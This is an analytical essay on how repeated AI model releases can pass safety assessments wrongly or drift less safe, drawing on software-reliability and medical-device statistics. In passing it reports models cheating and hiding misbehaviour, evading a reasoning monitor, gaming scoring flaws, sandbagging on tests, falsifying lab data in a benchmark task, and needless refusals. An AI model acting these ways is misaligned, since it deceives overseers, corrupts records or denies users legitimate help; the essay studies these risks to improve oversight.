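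If hazardous versions become better at looking safe, it is uncertain even whether a pass makes a version more or less likely to be safe. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's test environments, but it exploited flaws in the scoring of a separate task that did not look like a trap.

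Developers can also leave room for error by setting thresholds below the level at which they expect serious harm. A version that passes despite being slightly above such a threshold doesn't count as a false pass for lifetime error, because it doesn't have the hazard. For example, a threshold at half the dangerous level protects against a test that underestimates ability by up to a factor of two. This margin covers modest measurement errors, but it would not have covered the range of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

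Precaution works similarly. If Anthropic wrongly treats a model as meeting CB-1, the result is a false alarm, though it can block many legitimate questions. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are equally robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

When a developer is unsure whether a model meets a threshold, treating it as though it does risks a false alarm instead of a false pass. Anthropic did not treat Mythos 5.1 as meeting CB-2, so if its uncertain judgement was wrong, the result was a false pass unless the existing safeguards happened to be strong enough. Fable 5.1, the public configuration, had stricter biology filters than Mythos 5.1, which went only to vetted users.

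Once a developer assumes a model is dangerous, the model's safety depends on its safeguards, and a pass for the safeguards rests on much the same kind of evidence. Anthropic reported in its system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The value of this clean result from an adaptive search depends on how often the same search would have found such a jailbreak if one existed.

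Harmful tendencies are harder to guard against with precautions, because there is no filter for a model's own intentions, so developers rely on monitoring what the model does. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra's system card, as thezvi quotes it, reports that in some tests Astra was better than its predecessor at evading a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

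## Do successive versions hide the same hazards or new ones?

The chance of at least one false pass in a series of releases depends partly on the chance at each release and partly on whether false passes tend to happen together. As an example, suppose that each of 50 releases has a 5% chance of a false pass. The 5% is invented, and is higher than the earlier 0.6% to make the differences easier to see.

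If each of 50 releases independently has a 5% chance of error, lifetime error is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If instead a single flaw in the assessment is the only source of error, so that it misses a hazard in either all 50 versions or none, lifetime error is 5%, the same as for a single release.

Reality probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose 4 percentage points of each release's 5% chance of a false pass come from a flaw that makes the assessment miss the same hazard in every version. Then there is a 4% chance that this flaw makes all 50 versions false passes. In the other 96% of cases, each release has its own independent chance of about 1.04%, which brings the total for one release to 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104, or 5%. Lifetime error is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9896⁵⁰, or 43%.

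| | Independent false passes | Blind spot accounts for 4 of 5 points | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime error over 50 releases | 92% | 43% | 5% |
| Expected number of false passes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average number in a series that has at least one | 2.7 | 5.8 | 50 |

Dependence doesn't change the expected number of false passes. It makes a developer less likely to have any, but the false passes that do occur come in longer runs. In the all-or-none case, 19 developers out of 20 would never have a false pass, and the twentieth would have 50 in a row.

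Which case is worst depends on how the harm arises. If one hazardous version is enough to cause a catastrophe, independent false passes are much more dangerous. If harm grows in proportion to the number of hazardous versions, the three cases are equally bad on average. A long-lasting miss gives the developer more time to discover the hazard, but it also gives attackers more time to use it.

### What has to stay the same

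A false pass occurs when a version has a hazard and the assessment misses it, so false passes are correlated across versions only if both the hazard and the miss tend to carry over. A permanent gap in the tests doesn't make them correlated by itself. Suppose the assessments of 50 releases all omit requests in a certain language, and each version has an independent 5% chance of giving harmful help in that language. The false passes are then independent, and lifetime error is 92%.

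Gaps in the tests tend to persist because developers reuse test suites to compare models on the same scale. The same people also often write the prompts, and the same policy determines which dangers they look for. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy, so they would have missed it in any other version too. Some verdicts also depend directly on earlier ones, as Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Haiku 5.5 did, so one error can spread to several versions.

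Hazards can persist because versions share training data and sometimes parameters, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes further routes. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model trained on data generated by another model acquired some of that model's traits, even when the data did not visibly express them. Other studies found that hidden behaviours could survive later safety training. Blind spots can also grow if developers revise an automated evaluator using outputs it approved earlier, because each round may reinforce whatever it overlooks.

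But new versions can have hazards that their predecessors lacked, created by a new training signal, tool or ability. Calculator hacking, for example, appeared with GPT-5.1. A new version can also expose a new weakness in the test. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 behaved much better when told about the benchmark, but Fable 5.1 did not.

Finding the same fault in several versions doesn't prove that one version passed it to the next, because a shared cause could have produced it separately in each. Gong and colleagues argue that telling these cases apart takes both records of what each system came from and independent tests of the models derived from it. In either case, tests that miss the fault in one version will tend to miss it in the others, but the repairs differ. Correcting a fault in the original model may not fix models that have already inherited it.

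### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to build very reliable systems from unreliable programs. Several teams would each write a program for the same task, and the computer would take a majority vote. If the teams made unrelated mistakes, the vote would rarely be wrong. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled the probability of coinciding errors to work out when several programs are better than one. They also asked whether adding programs always helps or whether there is a best number.

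*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that experiments had shown separately written programs to improve reliability, but by much less than they would if their failures were independent. One reason is that programmers make similar errors. Another, which Littlewood and Miller identified in 1989, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other programs are more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

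The same applies to safety assessments. Suppose that half of all hazards are easy to detect and half are hard, and that an assessment misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. It misses 30% overall. If two teams use this method without any contact, the chance that both miss a hazard is

½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.5² = 13%

If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same hazard twice would be 0.3², or 9%. The 4-point difference is the variance of the miss rate across hazards, so it is zero only if every hazard is equally hard to detect.

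If a second method has different weaknesses, the two methods can miss fewer of the same hazards than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose the second method also misses 30% overall, but misses 50% of the hazards that are easy for the first method and 10% of the hard ones. Both methods then miss the same hazard only 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5), compared with 9% if their misses were independent (0.3 × 0.3). A developer choosing a second evaluator may therefore gain more from a different method than from a lower miss rate.

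The chance of missing a hazard also depends on how the developer combines evaluators' verdicts. If three evaluators each independently miss a hard kind of hazard 60% of the time, a developer that follows the majority will miss it 65% of the time, which is worse than relying on one evaluator. A developer that holds the version back whenever any evaluator flags it will miss the hazard only 22% of the time, but will have more false alarms.

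Outside evaluators of GPT-6.2 reached different results from OpenAI's, but evaluators from separate organisations may still share weaknesses. They may use the same public benchmarks, and a model that recognises tests and underperforms could mislead all of them.

### What an uneventful record is worth

Dependence between versions also determines how much a developer can learn about the next version from earlier ones. In the 50-release example, suppose the developer confirmed that none of the first ten was a false pass. If either all versions are false passes or none are, the remaining 40 are safe too. If false passes are independent, the eleventh release still has a 5% chance of being a false pass. In the intermediate case, the ten good versions rule out the blind spot, and the chance falls from 5% to about 1%.

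A developer usually knows only that nobody has reported serious harm. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much an assessor can infer from the failure-free record of a single, unchanged program. If the assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate, and the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An assessor with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years on one machine, before giving even odds of another billion.

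Littlewood and Strigini give a similar formula for products built by the same method. If all *n* products so far have been good, the next is good with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 good versions, the chance that the next is good is 21/22, or about 95%. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next 30 are all good is 21/51, or 41%, so the chance of at least one bad version is 59%. The earlier calculation for the same 30 releases gave 17%, because it treated the 0.6% chance of a false pass as known. The formula treats the products as independent trials with the same chance of success, which Littlewood and Strigini thought was probably optimistic.

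Assessors can do better if they have good reasons for confidence before operation begins. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, suggest starting on a small scale and expanding as the record of operation without mishaps grows. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a simple machine, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, has no dangerous design fault. After any period without a mishap, the assessor can be 94% confident that there will be none over a further period five times as long.

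This holds whatever the failure rate would be in the other 10% of cases. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have shown up already, and one that causes very few would probably stay hidden for the next period as well. The worst case is a failure rate between these two, and the 94% figure allows for it.

If the number of machines is growing, the safe period is shorter in calendar time because the fleet reaches the same amount of operation sooner. For a fleet that grows steadily, the factor of five falls to about 1.45. A model's record would likewise cover less time if the model were gaining users. Bishop and colleagues also doubt that a complex system based on machine learning could have a substantial chance of being free of faults, so a frontier model would need a weaker starting assumption.

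Rare faults can survive a great deal of use. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An attacker can search an AI model for such faults, so their rarity in ordinary use offers less protection.

Safety conclusions also depend on how detailed the records are. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A less detailed log would record only that four errors occurred. They found that less detailed data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A developer that knows only that no disaster followed a release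 has far less detail than either log provides.

### When the record carries over to a new version

Bishop and colleagues' method assumes that the system and its use don't change. They note that frequent upgrades break this assumption unless the developer can show convincingly that the changes don't make the system less safe. Under the stricter industrial safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too strict, because small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically.

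They list several reasons to believe that a new system is no worse than the old one, each of which leaves some doubt. For example, fixing a known defect usually helps but sometimes introduces another. One of the strongest reasons is that engineers have added an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, since the new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed too. This argument can apply when an AI developer adds a filter to an existing model, but not when it retrains the model, because training may change the model's answers to any request.

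Even a little doubt is expensive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a self-driving car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Under the paper's assumptions, this is enough for 95% confidence that the old version causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To make the same claim about a new version, the assessor needs more miles:

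| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had strong evidence in advance that the old version met its design goal but assumes only that the new one is probably at least as safe as the old. A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point, because even strong evidence that the old version is safe can't rule out that the new one is worse.

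Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, found a similar limit for an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. If they assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand clean winter scenarios were worth about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levelled off after that. They leave changes to the car's software for future work.

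A history of improvement doesn't guarantee that the next version will be safer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, point out that new functions or a new debugging team can interrupt a trend towards greater reliability, and that the most recent fix may have made the software worse. Measured safety can also decline from one generation of models to the next. A developer that releases a new version every couple of weeks, as OpenAI did in late 2026, leaves little time to build a record for each before the next arrives.

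A jump in capability makes it harder to argue that the new version is no worse, and it makes the old version's safety record weaker evidence about the new one. Suppose an older model's safeguards sometimes failed and it gave advice about weapons, but the advice was too poor to be useful, so nobody was harmed. If a much more capable model has the same safeguards and they fail equally often, its advice may work. The older model's clean record showed that its safeguards and limited ability were safe together, and the new model keeps only the safeguards. The old record is much better evidence about a small update with roughly the same abilities.

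The Boeing 737 MAX updated an airliner with decades of service, but flight-control software added in the update contributed to two fatal crashes. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the aircraft as an example of how wrong an assessment before operation can be, even when it is thorough and costly.

### Testing old versions again

A developer that creates a new kind of test can run it on earlier versions as well as the latest one. If the test finds the same hazard in all of them, the earlier assessments shared a blind spot. The developer can then withdraw old versions still in use or add safeguards to them, and reconsider any verdict that relied on a comparison with them. If the test flags only the latest version, the hazard is probably new, and an older version may be a safe fallback. If it flags none, the old verdicts become somewhat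 more credible, because a method with different weaknesses has supported them.

In the earlier series, a blind spot accounts for 4 of the 5 points. Suppose that after ten releases the developer adds a test with an 80% chance of exposing the hazard behind the blind spot and, if the test exposes it, blocks later versions that have it. The expected number of false passes over the series falls from 2.5 to about 1.2. Lifetime error stays at 43% because, in every series with the blind spot, the first version has already passed wrongly.

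Williams and colleagues did something close to this when they applied their replay method to GPT-5 releases already in use. They already knew about calculator hacking, so this was more a check of the method than a search for hidden hazards, but a developer could use it to look for unknown ones.

An advantage of testing old versions is that they were frozen before the new test existed, so nobody can have adjusted them to pass it. To reproduce what users had, the developer must keep the standing instructions, filters and tools of the time as well as the model's parameters.

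Retesting earlier versions with new tests can still miss a hazard that the developer's staff never thought of, because every new test they write may omit it too. An outside evaluator with its own list of hazards has a better chance of finding it.

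## Can safety decline if each version is only compared with the last?

Lifetime error is a measure of wrong verdicts, but if the standard changes with each release, a series of releases can become less safe even when every verdict is right.

Suppose a developer tests each new version on a large set of harmful requests and releases it only if its refusal rate is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. That one point is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the rule allows. If the first version refuses 98% of the requests and the next refuses 97%, the developer releases the new version, and 97% becomes the standard for the one after. If each new version loses the full point, the refusal rate after twelve more releases is 86%. The share of harmful requests that the model helps with has then risen from 2% to 14%, even though every comparison was correct.

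Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A new drug can win approval if trials show that it is not much worse than an existing one. If the next drug is compared only with that newer drug, a series of correct approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

Better tests don't prevent bio-creep. Suppose a new version is half a point less safe than the last, the margin is one point, and the test has a 5% error limit. With 1,000 requests to each version, the new version passes about 19% of the time. With 10,000 it passes about 77% of the time, and with 100,000 almost always. More data make it easier to confirm that the loss is within the margin, so small losses pass more often. A stricter error limit would slow the decline by making approval harder, but it wouldn't cap the total loss, because the rule still allows a small loss at each release.

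After *k* releases, the total loss can reach *k* times the margin if the changes tend in one direction. Gains and losses may cancel out, but a developer that wants its model to turn away fewer legitimate users has a reason to make each version refuse less than the last.

Zhang and colleagues' non-inferiority test compares an update with the model in use, so each upgrade may be slightly worse than the one before, within the test's tolerance, and these losses can add up. Thomas and colleagues' program for repeated policy improvement avoids this problem by keeping its minimum acceptable performance at the estimated performance of the original policy.

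### Updates to medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in medical software, such as programs that check brain scans for blocked blood vessels. The US Food and Drug Administration approved these programs only in a fixed form and reviewed later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed that a company could agree with the agency in advance on how to test changes, then release those that passed without further review. Software is much easier to change than a drug, so the series of changes could be long.

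In the simulations, a program decides whether each patient has a condition and is scored on the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable compared with an earlier program if neither score is more than five points lower and at least one is higher.

Two simple policies apply this rule with a 5% error limit. One compares each update with the original program, and the other with the latest approved program. In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the program in use, but two in a row lowered both scores by 1.25 points. The policy that compared updates with the latest program approved about nine over 200 rounds, and both scores fell from 79% to about 72%. Under the policy that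 compared updates with the original, the scores fell by only about a point.

Comparing updates with the original program worked worse in the second simulation, in which the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved every ten rounds. Once the software was far better than the original, it could lose most of that gain and still pass. The policy that used the original program approved about 42 updates and ended at 75%, while the one that used the latest program approved about three and ended at 80%.

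| Policy | Both scores after steady small losses | Both scores after rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the original | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with the latest approved | 72% | 80% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 78% | 80% |
| Limit the bad approval and benchmark ratios | 78% | 80% |

The last two policies are Feng and colleagues' own designs. Both require an update to be acceptable against every program approved so far. They test it against the oldest program first and stop at the first failure, so the extra comparisons don't raise the chance of a bad approval. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable against any earlier approved program, so creep counts as an error.

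The first design limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a window of recent rounds (15 in the simulations). It uses the union bound to divide the 0.2 among the tests in the window, and each test's share becomes available again when the test leaves the window. With an infinite window, no share would ever become available again, and the policy would have little power to approve anything.

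The second design allows a company more errors if its software keeps improving. A benchmark is an approved program that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The design limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and applies a similar limit to wrongly chosen benchmarks. Feng and colleagues didn't divide by the number of approvals because a company could inflate it by switching back and forth between two programs, each acceptable when compared with the other.

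Neither design made a bad approval in the two simulations above, but both were slower to accept good updates. When every proposal improved both scores by four points, the scores averaged about 75% over the run under the first design and 76% under the second, compared with 77% when the latest program was the reference and 79% when every update was accepted. All four policies ended at about 80%.

The guarantees also need the ranking of programs to stay fairly constant. In a simulation where the better program changed over time, the first design ended at 63%, while never updating would have given 77%. A similar problem could affect AI models if attackers' methods change, because the version that best resisted last year's attacks may not be the best at resisting this year's. Feng and colleagues doubted that any automatic policy could both limit errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly.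 They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### What frontier developers compare with

Comparing a model with an earlier one doesn't always allow safety to decline gradually. Anthropic concluded that Claude Haiku 5.5 fell short of the CB-2 weapons threshold because it was less capable than models that also fell short. If A is no more capable than B, and B is no more capable than C, then A is no more capable than C. This holds however long the chain is, though the argument can fail if the ranking is wrong.

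If the rule allows a margin at each comparison, small increases in capability can add up. Each of twelve models might not be significantly more capable than the one before it, yet the twelfth could be significantly more capable than the first. Anthropic's policy requires a separate risk analysis for a model that is significantly more capable than every model the company has already analysed. This limits the accumulated increase as long as a model that skips the analysis doesn't become a reference for the next.

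Many developers also consider marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, list several baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure. A release decision can only affect what the release changes, and changes are easier to measure than the total risk of a rare catastrophe.

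A principle in European transport regulation also sets a relative standard, requiring a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. The rule allows no margin for loss, so it doesn't permit a gradual decline if regulators apply it correctly.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues are more critical of the competitor baseline, which at least six of the thirteen published frameworks mentioned or implied in October 2025. Under OpenAI's version, the company could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which it has since rewritten, had a similar clause. Google DeepMind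 said it might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model take time and money but achieve little if an attacker can use another model that is just as capable. This assumes that attackers know about the other model, that they can easily switch to it, and that having both models helps them no more than having one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together. Accidents also depend on the number of users, so a second model that gives bad medical advice harms more people. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both nearly doubles the risk.

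OpenAI's last condition would stop two companies from undercutting each other in turn, if both followed it and judged each other's safeguards correctly. The least careful developer could still pull the others down towards its level. Each company could also accept a small increase in risk that looks harmless by itself, and the brief compares the result to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

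The baseline determines whether anyone notices risk building up across releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which they used.

Suppose that novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 10% of the time without AI, that each new model raises the best available rate by two percentage points, and that a company accepts an increase of up to three. Ten models in a row would pass if each were compared with the post-AI baseline, the best rate already available, and the rate would reach 30%. The second model would fail against the pre-AI baseline of 10%, because it brings the total increase to four points. The post-AI baseline is still the right one for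 measuring what a single release adds, since withholding the tenth model would prevent only the last two points of the increase.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines absolute and relative tests. Developers that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. This rule contains no exception for a model that resembles an earlier one.

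A model that passes the relative test gets less outside scrutiny. After a release, a developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a model already proven comparably safe is also exempt from the Code's requirement for independent evaluation. The developer must justify both the choice of reference model and the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office.

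*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and uses similar safeguards on the others, it needn't repeat all the work. There is little chance for errors to accumulate because each smaller model is compared directly with one that was fully assessed.

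A longer chain would be riskier, because if a model that used the exemption could serve as the reference for its successor, small losses could add up for a long time without outside evaluation. Allowing only fully assessed models as references would prevent this. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the reference as a model already shown to comply with the Code. That description by itself would not exclude a model that had used the exemption, because such a model can also comply.

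The Code also has a baseline that moves by design. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for each model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it, but the level of capability that companies have to protect rises whenever someone publishes the parameters of a stronger model.

### Does safety improve between generations?

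Comparing each model only with the last would do little harm if new models were reliably safer than old ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they are, using 40 simulated office tasks called ODCV-Bench. Each task gives the model a target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule.

In one task, the model must recruit at least 50 patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database are eligible. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the originals data entry errors. Li and colleagues ran each task with two wordings, one that demanded the result and one that only encouraged it. Four AI models judged each run. The table shows the share of runs in which the median judgement was that the model had deliberately broken a rule.

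| Model family | Versions | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
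| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were too large to explain by chance. For GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, the average severity of the violations fell by more than chance would explain. Li and colleagues warn that the tasks are synthetic, that nobody checked the AI judges' scores by hand, and that the results don't estimate how often models misbehave in real use.

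The GPT result also shows how a decline could go unnoticed when each version is compared only with the last. OpenAI released at least GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and the benchmark results don't show whether the 15-point rise came in one jump or several smaller ones. Three equal steps would each have added about four violations in 80 runs, which could easily be chance. The change is obvious when GPT-5.5 is compared directly with GPT-5.1.

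Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 harmful prompts to two generations of models from four developers. Professional red teamers wrote the prompts, half text-only and half text with an image, and human annotators rated the answers for harm.

The share of prompts that succeeded rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two of Mistral's Pixtral models, and from 39% to 34% between two of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would make the declines in safety larger, and a slightly lower figure for the older Qwen model, which would leave almost no improvement between the Qwen models. Different annotators rated each generation, so differences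 between raters may explain part of any change.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused outright much less often than their predecessors. A model that refuses almost everything is safe by this measure, but a developer has good reasons to make it more helpful. Fewer needless refusals and weaker protection both lower the refusal rate, so a developer has to measure them separately, with harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

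Concordia AI, which monitors the risks of models from 15 developers, found that risk scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low and stable over the year to late 2025. Across all the models, though, the highest risk scores rose from the year before by 17% for chemical weapons, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but did about equally well on safety tests.

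If two versions both refuse 98% of harmful requests, a non-inferiority test on refusal rates finds no decline in safety, even if the newer version gives much better help with the other 2%.

None of this proves bio-creep at any developer. Both generation studies compare only two points in each model family, so they can't show a series of small declines that each pass a check. They do show that safety can fall between generations, so a developer can't assume later gains will make up for small losses.

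### Fixing the reference

The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the same reference. In the refusal example, if each version had to be within one point of the original, none could fall below 97%. The medical simulations show the weakness of this rule. If one version reached 99.5%, the next could lose 2.5 points and still pass. Comparing each version with every earlier one, as Feng and colleagues' own policies do, solves this. The best version so far then sets the standard, so any version after one at 99.5% would have to reach at least 98.5%.

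To do this, a developer must keep its old versions working and run each new test on them as well as on the new one. It must also decide what to do when a version is better on one measure and worse on another, since no model may ever beat every predecessor on every measure. Feng and colleagues handled two scores, while a frontier assessment has dozens. Comparison with a reference version guarantees only that safety hasn't become much worse, so if that version helped with too many harmful requests, its successors may too.

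An absolute floor avoids that problem, and the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks are meant to work this way. But a floor limits the total loss only if it stays fixed. OpenAI's first framework didn't mention competitors' models, while the second added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to them. Such a change can be justified, but a developer that lowers its floor whenever a rival does is again using a relative baseline.

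The way a threshold is applied can also shift gradually. Judgments about the CB-2 threshold rest partly on earlier ones, as when Anthropic compared the weaknesses of Opus 5.5 with those of Mythos 5.1. If each judgment allows a little more than the one before, the threshold can become looser in practice while its wording stays the same.

Periodically assessing all deployed models gives a developer a chance to catch this decline. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models every three to six months, more often than the expert reviews that Feng and colleagues proposed. A developer that releases a model every two weeks would make about 13 releases in six months, so a one-point margin per release would allow a loss of up to 13 points before the next full review. Reviewing every three months would roughly halve that.

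The review must use a fixed standard, though. If reviewers only check whether the models are about as safe as in the last report, creep continues at a slower pace. They should also reopen old verdicts when a rating those verdicts depend on changes, as Anthropic's estimate of Claude Fable 5's alignment risk did.

A review of all the models together can consider what separate assessments leave out, such as the total number of users and whether an attacker could combine two models. A company's report can't cover combinations with other companies' models in the same detail, because it knows little about their safeguards. The build-up in the frog story happens across the industry, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues think it is more likely if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

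## Would an error budget across releases work?

A developer can limit lifetime error by setting an error budget, a maximum lifetime error that it fixes in advance and divides among its release decisions. Decision *r* gets a share δᵣ, and the assessment for that release must have at most a probability δᵣ of passing a hazardous version. By the union bound, lifetime error is then at most the sum of the shares, whether or not the mistakes are related.

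With a total budget δ of 5% and 50 planned releases, each decision could get 0.1%. A developer that doesn't know how many versions it will release can use shrinking shares, such as δ/(*r*(*r* + 1)) for release *r*. The first decision then gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Because 1/(*r*(*r* + 1)) equals 1/*r* − 1/(*r* + 1), the first *r* shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(*r* + 1)), which stays below 5% however many releases there are.

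Every test uses up a share of the error budget, even if the model fails it. If a developer repairs a version that failed and tests it again, the second test needs its own share.

If each release gets a smaller share of the error budget than the last, a test of fixed size eventually can't meet the share. Suppose a version is hazardous if it helps with at least 1% of harmful requests, and each release is tested on 500 new prompts. A version that helps with exactly 1% would get a perfect score 0.66% of the time, so even a perfect score can't meet a share below 0.66%. The third release would already need a longer test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the shares have a finite total and there is a fixed limit on the strength of evidence from one attempt, the series will eventually stop accepting updates.

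*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which deals with updates to policies already in use, adopts a rule that recovers some of the budget. When a test approves an update, its share of the budget carries over to the next test, so only failed tests use up their shares permanently. If the approval was correct, no error has occurred and the share is still available. If it was wrong, lifetime error has already occurred and saving the share would not have prevented it. With the shrinking shares above, a developer whose first 49 versions all passed could give the fiftieth test 4.9%, almost the whole budget.

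### Three kinds of guarantee

Several recent systems put such budgets into practice for software that keeps changing. They limit different things.

| System | What it limits | Limit in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Continual validation | Chance of ever deploying a version with too many false positives | 0.5% |
| Statistical Gödel Machines | Chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score | 5% |
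| TRUST | Expected share of accepted updates that lose too much performance | 30% |

Sun and colleagues designed a procedure called continual validation for AI agents that analyse data. When a developer or the agent itself proposes an update, the validator freezes the new version and only then simulates studies in which the correct conclusion is that there is no effect. The studies cover several scenarios that differ in, for example, sample size and dropout rate. The validator runs the new version and a fixed standard analysis on the same studies and computes an upper confidence bound on the new version's false-positive rate. The new version goes into use only if that bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario.

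Update *r* gets a share of 6 × 0.4%/(π²*r*²), which is about 0.24% for the first update and 0.0024% for the tenth. The remaining 0.1% of the budget covers possible mistakes about the standard analysis. Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of ever deploying a version above 4.52% in a tested scenario is at most 0.5%, however many updates there are and whoever chooses them. The bound holds even if the proposer is trying to get a bad version through, because the proposer can't see the simulated studies before the version is frozen.

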